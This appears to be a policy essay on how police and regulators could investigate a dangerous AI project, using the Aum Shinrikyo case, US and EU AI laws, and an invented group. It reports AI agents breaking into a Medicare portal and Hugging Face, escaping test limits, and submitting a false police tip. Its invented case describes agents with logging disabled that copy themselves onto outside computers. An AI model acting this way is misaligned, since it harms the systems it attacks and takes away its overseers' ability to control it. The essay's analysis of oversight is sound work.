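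Personal connections raise a less formal problem. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding body. Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter asking the government what safeguards it had put in place (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Holding both posts could make a junior official hesitate to start an inquiry, though it is not evidence that anyone blocked one.

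The US government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but it may not punish a company for what it says. In March 2026, federal judge Rita Lin wrote that the government's actions against Anthropic appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026).

This rule protects companies from political revenge, but a company under legitimate investigation could also invoke it, much as Asahara called the Namino raids religious persecution. Officials can prepare for that by recording their grounds before they act. Their defence would be weak if the file began with a politician's complaint about the company's opinions.

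### Developers who would welcome replacement

Some people in AI think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to succeed humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), as saying that biological extinction was "not the point", because the light of human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

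Levandowski's church took a milder position. Its website described "a peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge of the planet", according to a news item copied to the FreeBSD forums. Control would pass from people alone to people and machines together, so the church was not calling for human extinction.

These opinions are legal. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), even advocating a crime is protected in the United States unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Sutton's remark is far from meeting that test, since he described a future he could accept and did not urge anyone to do anything.

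Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people with such aims were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. Asked what exactly he would ban, he named attempts to create AI that is designed to pursue its own interests and is powerful enough to defeat people. Because his proposed offence concerns what someone builds, it would apply equally to a developer who built such a system for money and had no opinion about humanity's successors.

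Pro-replacement beliefs are also poor evidence that someone is planning harm, because many harmless people would share them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 developers intends to release a dangerous system deliberately, and that half of these people welcome replacement, compared with 5 per cent of other developers. A developer who welcomes replacement is then ten times as likely as the average developer to be planning harm, but the probability is still only about 1 in 10,000. Police who investigated everyone with the belief would investigate roughly 10,000 people for each plotter they found, and would miss half of the plotters.

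Critics sometimes infer danger from doctrine alone. Longtermism, for example, gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Emile Torres, a former supporter, told AFP that it rested on the kind of principles people had used to justify mass murder (*The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, Hürriyet Daily News). This may be a reason to argue against longtermism, but an investigator could not tell from the label whether a developer would condone mass murder, because many longtermists work on AI to prevent human extinction.

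A suspect's beliefs are more useful as evidence once there is also evidence of an act. US courts allow prosecutors to use a defendant's statements to prove motive or intent, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that they could not use a man's membership in a racist prison gang when it proved only his abstract beliefs. Asahara's sermon in praise of poa became much stronger evidence once Sakamoto had disappeared. A closer AI equivalent would be a developer who welcomed the replacement of humans by AI and had also been caught disabling a model's safety controls.

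The attorney general's 2008 guidelines barred the FBI from collecting information on Americans "solely" to monitor activities the First Amendment protects. Agents could still read a suspect's public statements while looking into a possible crime. An agent who overlooked the word "solely" might ignore a confession because it appeared in a manifesto.

### The civil-liberties case for restraint

Japan's history is a strong argument against letting officials police people's beliefs about AI. The police used the Peace Preservation Law, which was meant for communists, against religious groups. A law against dangerous AI beliefs would give future governments a similar power, and Judge Lin's ruling suggests that the temptation to punish a disliked AI company is real.

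Officials can also be wrong about the technology itself. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption as a weapon and wanted to require a license to publish it. Encryption now protects bank payments and private messages. If courts had deferred to national security claims, professors could have needed permission to publish ordinary research. Barthold sees the fear of AI as the latest of many panics over new communications technologies. FIRE argues that courts should extend free-speech protection to new media, as they have before.

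Dislike of a company makes bad laws easier to pass. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, condemned nudification apps and Musk's chatbot Grok, but he thought xAI had a good case against Minnesota's ban on such apps because the state had written it far too broadly. Only one state legislator had voted against the ban.

AI research would suffer if officials treated alarming work as suspicious. Safety researchers deliberately train deceptive models and test whether systems can evade supervision so that they can learn to prevent these behaviours. A detective who did not know the field could find their files very incriminating. The Nagano police made a similar mistake when they suspected Yoshiyuki Kono because of his photographic chemicals, and an AI laboratory would have far more material that police could misread.

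These arguments are strong against licensing opinions, watching people because of their philosophy, or banning broad categories of output. They are much weaker against a search under a warrant for evidence of a specific crime. They also allow for safety rules that apply to every developer of a powerful system, whatever that developer believes, though such rules can still be badly drafted.

### Where the comparison with Aum breaks down

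By the end of 1989 Aum's members had committed four murders. Police knew that a family was missing, and they had a badge and a list of people with a motive. This was reason enough to investigate Aum without predicting what it would do with a new technology. An AI project, however, could become extremely dangerous without first hurting anyone or breaking any law. Officials who did nothing might then be obeying the law, and it would be unfair to blame their reluctance.

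An AI project may also differ from Aum in intent. Aum's nerve gas had no plausible peaceful use, but a company training a powerful model usually has a peaceful purpose, and its staff may sincerely believe that the model is safe. According to Onwurah's letter, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Computer-crime law generally requires that a person intended the break-in, so if nobody did, detectives may have a victim and a complete record of the intrusion but no obvious suspect.

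Satyan 7 was also much easier to disable than a finished AI model. Its machinery stood in one building, and its fumes left traces in the soil. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit it in under fifteen minutes. Police who seized every computer at a developer's offices might still miss a working copy in another country, and once a developer has published weights, nobody can reliably recall them.

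Training a leading model is easier to find, because it still requires large data centres full of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and suppliers. Officials could locate and enter these data centres, much as they could a chemical plant. But the developer is least likely to have harmed anyone during training, so officials may be able to reach the project only before there is a crime they could cite when applying for a warrant.

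## A procedure for investigating a protected AI project

Japanese officials had grounds to search Aum months before the subway attack, but nobody had settled in advance who would decide, which offence to name or how long to wait. A police force or regulator that may have to investigate an AI project can settle these questions before it has a suspect. Each of the nine steps in the table responds to something that went wrong in Japan.

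| Step | What went wrong in Japan | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Record complaints in one place | Families, villagers and lawyers complained to different offices | Entries have no named officer or next action |
| Name one lead agency | The NPA could not order Tokyo's detectives to join | Two agencies are each waiting for the other |
| Define triggers by conduct, never by belief | Police wanted stronger evidence because Aum was a religion | The same facts lead to action against a firm but not a church, or the reverse |
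| Identify the offence or inspection power | Officials were still looking for a warrant offence after the soil result | The draft warrant names an offence nobody would investigate for its own sake |
| Secure technical experts | Detectives still suspected Kono after a chemist had ruled him out | Investigators keep asking until an expert gives the answer they want |
| Set a date for the decision | Leaders called a search premature and set no new date | Leaders extend the date twice for the same reason |
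| Limit leaks | A newspaper reported the soil result, and Aum destroyed evidence | Reporters ask about dates, or the project starts moving data |
| Act at all sites together | The NPA and MPD disagreed about searching Tokyo first | One team wants a date of its own |
| Allow prompt court review | Officers feared that a mistaken search would become a constitutional dispute | Police keep equipment for months without a hearing |

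### Two late reports in 2026

Officials may learn very late what an AI system has done, even when its developer is willing to tell them. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent took both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

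OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the incident, then at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. He also said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

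The second incident was less serious but took almost as long to become known. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the website's records. The site had treated it as spam and not forwarded it.

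It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of such cases minimal, which seems fair for a tip that no detective read. But the police had held the evidence since July with no reason to look at it, and depended entirely on the company to tell them about it.

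Developers can also miss incidents when they search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. The scan found three cases but missed a batch of records, so the company didn't discover a fourth, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

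In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that one of the incidents had gone undetected for about three months. They noted that Anthropic had started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and criticised Anthropic for being unwilling to give them information they had requested. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer such requests.

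Both companies eventually reported their own incidents, but a project that behaved like Aum would not, so investigators would have to rely on victims, suppliers and people who had left it.

### What the new laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than these laws do.

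| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside check | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days | None required | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Annual private audit from 2028 | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
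| EU AI Act, with enforcement against general-purpose models since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" for the riskiest models | Evaluation by the European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, backed by fines |

The three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the laws would probably not have required a report of either 2026 incident. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition is very similar, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

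If the definition had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to send its email at least 26 days earlier under a 72-hour deadline, and at least 14 days earlier under California's 15-day deadline. Neither deadline would have helped the company find the breach sooner, because California's runs from discovery and the others work in much the same way. A company that searches its records thoroughly may therefore have more to report than one that doesn't.

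California's and Illinois's laws do not let officials enter a developer's premises or order the developer to stop training a model. New York's law also relies on disclosure and fines, although a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In New York and Illinois, large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that New York requires them to file before developing or operating a frontier model in the state.

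This resembles a licence, but the penalty for ignoring it may be trivial. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text passed earlier in the legislature, set the penalty at $1,000 a day. Over a year, that would cost the smallest company covered less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to independent verification. The company must give auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but it sends the state only a redacted report. A private auditor could therefore know more about a project than the officials responsible for public safety. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own safety framework, which does not establish whether a model is safe.

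The EU comes closest to letting officials act before harm occurs. The Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and ask for access to its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, have it withdrawn, or fine a company that refuses to comply. These powers do not include entering a laboratory to inspect a model in training, and the AI Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. National authorities can separately inspect business premises under EU product rules, but these rules concern AI systems sold or used in the EU.

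The size thresholds in the American laws leave out many possible projects. Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would be exempt from them. In California, smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Someone who modifies a downloaded or stolen model with little computing power would probably fall outside the law altogether, because a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in the Act that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be needed.

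The thresholds spare small companies paperwork, which is reasonable for most of them. But a group like Aum, which had large assets and wanted to avoid attention, could easily keep its revenue below the limit, and officials would then have to investigate it under ordinary criminal law.

### An invented case: complaints, a lead agency and triggers

Suppose an invented group, the Successor Fellowship, teaches that AI should replace humanity. It runs a church in California, rents space in a data centre in Nevada and keeps backups on servers in Ireland. Its engineers have modified a model that anyone can download, and the group earns $40 million a year, so the state laws on frontier models do not cover it.

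On day 1 a former volunteer tells a Californian labour office that the Fellowship has kept his passport and owes him wages. On day 9 a hospital tells the Nevada police that an AI agent has broken into its network from an address at the data centre. On day 16 a former Fellowship engineer tells California's attorney general that the group's leaders switched off their agents' activity logs and tested whether the agents could copy themselves onto outside computers.

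Three offices now hold one complaint each. Each complaint has an innocent explanation by itself, so the offices need to combine them. A shared register would let an official see that the church, the data-centre tenant and the volunteer's employer were the same organisation, if it recorded companies' owners as well as their names. Aum bought chemicals through a front company, so a register of names alone would not have linked the purchases to Aum.

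If officials recorded every grievance against a church, the register could become a file on its members, and rivals or angry relatives could fill it with false accusations. Recording only alleged acts and deleting unsupported complaints after a fixed period, such as two years, would be safer, but officials would lose some early clues.

California, Illinois and New York all give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI. In California and Illinois, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. This would work poorly in the Fellowship's case, because only its victims and former members are likely to report it. The hospital break-in would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt.

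The next step is to decide whether a regulator or the police should lead. A regulator may understand the technology better and can ask questions before anyone has committed a crime, but the police can get a search warrant. In this case the FBI should clearly lead, because someone has attacked a hospital's computers and the evidence is in several places. The labour office can continue with the wage complaint, but it should tell the FBI before it visits the church.

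With one lead agency, a mistaken theory can spread through the whole investigation, as the suspicion of Kono did in Nagano. The FBI could reduce this risk by assigning one investigator to argue for innocent explanations. The new state laws do not settle who would lead a criminal case. In New York, the financial services office and the attorney general share enforcement, according to Davis Polk. California and Illinois allow officials to pass incident reports to federal agencies but do not require it.

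The FBI then has to decide whether the facts justify an investigation. A list of triggers agreed in advance might include:

- an intrusion traced to the project's computers
- the removal of logs or safety controls from a system that can act on the internet
- the use of front companies to hide large purchases of computing power
- threats against people who want to leave, or the confiscation of their documents
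- false statements to an inspector.

One trigger would oblige the lead agency to open a file and ask questions, and two from independent sources would oblige it to consider applying for a warrant. The Fellowship meets three triggers. At this stage, the agency would give no weight to the Fellowship's belief that AI should replace humanity. Officials can test a proposed step by asking whether they would take it against an ordinary software company. If they would, the Fellowship's religion is no reason to hold back. Otherwise, they should not take that step against the Fellowship.

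A fixed list of triggers can miss a danger that nobody anticipated, and a careful group can learn to avoid setting them off. Legitimate safety research will also set off some of them. The list should therefore require officials to look into a project without requiring them to search it.

### Choosing the power and finding experts

The FBI could base its warrant on the hospital break-in or on the volunteer's passport, but the break-in is the better choice. It is serious in its own right, and the evidence is likely to be on the servers in Nevada. The passport case may be easier to prove, but officers looking for a passport would have little reason to examine those servers. It would also be a pretext if their real concern was the agents.

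The Fellowship may deny intent and say that its agent acted by itself. The engineer's statement would weaken that defence, because it suggests that the leaders wanted the agents to spread and had removed the means of supervising them. Before a search, the FBI must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone committed the offence and that evidence of it is in the places named, but it does not have to prove intent.

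If the hospital had not noticed the break-in, the FBI would have had a much weaker case. American inspectors can sometimes enter a business without evidence of a particular offence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer turns them away, but that a judge can grant one under a neutral inspection programme. The state laws on frontier models create no such programme for AI.

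A legislature could create a procedure for investigating AI projects at the largest data centres, whoever rents them, and let a judge pause a training run for up to 14 days on evidence of a specific danger. Each pause should require a judge's approval because idle data centres are expensive and a government could abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. The procedure would still miss a small group that modified an existing model on ordinary equipment.

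The FBI also needs people who can interpret the engineer's account. It could employ its own specialists or borrow them from companies and universities. Permanent staff are expensive and may fall behind the technology, while outside experts may have worked for the suspect's competitors or own shares in them. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and a similar rule would be sensible for police experts. The EU has an independent scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. President Trump created a voluntary government review of new frontier models in June 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but a secretive group would not volunteer for it.

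The experts first test the innocent explanation. In this case, they tell the FBI that laboratories check whether agents can copy themselves, but normally on computers with no outside connection. The break-in at the hospital suggests that the Fellowship's agents had such a connection. The experts also advise officers on how to disconnect and copy the servers without destroying evidence.

### Setting a date

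On day 16 the FBI official in charge sets day 44 as the deadline for a decision. By then the official must search the Fellowship's premises, close the case or extend the deadline, giving written reasons. Waiting instead for the evidence to reach a certain standard sounds more careful but can go on indefinitely. However, a deadline may lead investigators to rush and take a weak application to a judge. None of the four AI laws sets officials a deadline for deciding whether to use criminal powers, although the American ones set deadlines for companies.

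Officials should also estimate the risk of waiting. If the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent each week, the chance that it happens within *n* weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1 per cent is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figure for a project like this.

| Length of delay | Example | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Reporting deadline in New York and Illinois | 0.4% |
| 15 days | Reporting deadline in California | 2% |
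| 28 days | The FBI's deadline in the invented case | 4% |
| 83 days | From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 11% |
| 124 days | From the soil result to the subway attack | 16% |

The result depends heavily on the weekly figure. At 0.1 per cent a week, a 124-day delay carries a risk of less than 2 per cent, but at 5 per cent the risk is about 60 per cent. The risk can also change during an investigation. Aum was less able to attack after destroying most of its sarin, but more willing once it expected a raid.

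Waiting may prevent a mistaken search but may also allow serious harm, so officials have to compare the two risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the FBI estimates on day 16 that a search has a 30 per cent chance of being a mistake. Further inquiries would reduce this to 20 per cent by day 30 and 10 per cent by day 44. If serious harm counts as 100 units, the expected harm from each choice is 100 times the chance of serious harm before the search, plus the chance of a mistaken search times the harm it would do.

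| Situation | Weekly risk | Cost of a mistaken search | Expected cost of searching at once | Expected cost of waiting until day 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 16 | 1% | 5 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Day 16, with a lower risk | 0.1% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Day 16, with a costlier mistake | 1% | 25 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Day 30, after a leak | 5% | 25 | 5.0 | 12.3 |

In the case described in the first row, the FBI should search at once. It should wait if the danger is much smaller or if a mistaken search would do much more damage. A mistake could hurt innocent members, disrupt legitimate research and make officials afraid to act next time. The Ark of Jesus affair had given Japanese police reason to fear such a mistake.

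The calculation optimistically assumes that a search ends the danger. A hidden copy of the model might survive, or the search might provoke an attack. The calculation is mainly useful for making leaders state how likely and how bad they think each outcome is, so that colleagues can challenge those estimates.

### Leaks and simultaneous searches

Suppose the FBI uses the figures in the third row and decides to wait. On day 30 a reporter asks its press office about a planned raid in Nevada, and the data-centre operator notices that the Fellowship has begun copying large files. The FBI now puts the weekly risk at 5 per cent, because the group may act before it loses its equipment. Searching at once is now much better than waiting. Without the leak, waiting would still have been slightly better on day 30, at 4.5 units against 5 for searching at once.

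The Japanese police faced a similar change on 1 January 1995, when the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the soil result, but they had no agreed plan for responding. The FBI could agree in advance to meet within hours of a leak and either search or record its reasons for not searching. But anyone could then provoke a premature raid by calling a reporter, so officials should first check whether the suspects are reacting to the leak.

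Preventing leaks means limiting how many people know the plan, which can deprive investigators of useful information. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and lets only staff with a specific need to know see reports about a company's internal use of its models. These rules protect the reports, but somebody still has to decide which other investigators need them. A practical compromise is to share the evidence widely among the agencies involved, but tell only the people carrying out the search when and where it will happen.

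Several Tokyo police officers belonged to Aum, but it would be wrong to bar officers from a case because of their religion. The FBI could instead ask everyone on the team to declare any personal or financial ties to the target, including membership, family connections and shares.

Officers enter the Californian church and the data centre at the same hour on day 31, while Irish police secure the backups under their own law. Searching the church first, where the witnesses are, would need fewer officers, but someone there could warn the data centre or delete files remotely. Simultaneous searches matter even more than they did at Kamikuishiki, because a model can be copied within minutes. To coordinate with the Irish police, the FBI must have approached the Irish authorities well before the leak.

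A larger operation costs more and gives more people a chance to reveal it. It can also harm other businesses that use the same data centre. The warrant should therefore identify the Fellowship's machines so that officers do not disconnect everyone else's. The state AI laws do not help with coordinated searches, and an American warrant could not authorise a search in Ireland.

### Prompt court review

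A judge has approved the search after hearing only from the FBI, so the Fellowship needs an early chance to respond. American law allows people to ask a court for the return of seized property, but it does not guarantee a ruling within days. A guaranteed hearing within a week would be better. At the hearing, the Fellowship could challenge the warrant, ask for copies of files it needs for worship or business, and argue that the FBI had targeted its beliefs.

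The procedure must specify how much evidence the FBI has to reveal at that hearing. Revealing everything may expose the engineer or help suspects destroy other copies, but the Fellowship cannot make a proper challenge if it is told nothing. A judge could examine the most sensitive material privately, with help from an independent expert, and give the Fellowship a summary. This takes court time and money, and the judge may still misunderstand the technology. In the EU, the Court of Justice can review fines that the Commission imposes on AI companies, though usually long after the event.

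Quick review can also justify an earlier search, because a mistaken search does less damage if an innocent group can recover its computers and clear its name within days. Reducing that damage from 25 units to 5 would have made it better for the FBI to search on day 16 than to wait.

If the servers show that the Fellowship's leaders told an agent to find outside computers it could run on, and that it chose the hospital's, the FBI can seek charges and ask the judge to let it keep the equipment. If they show instead that another customer of the data centre attacked the hospital, and that the engineer had misunderstood an ordinary safety test, the FBI should return the computers, pay for any damage and publicly say that it was wrong. Otherwise the group could remain under suspicion for months, as Kono did.
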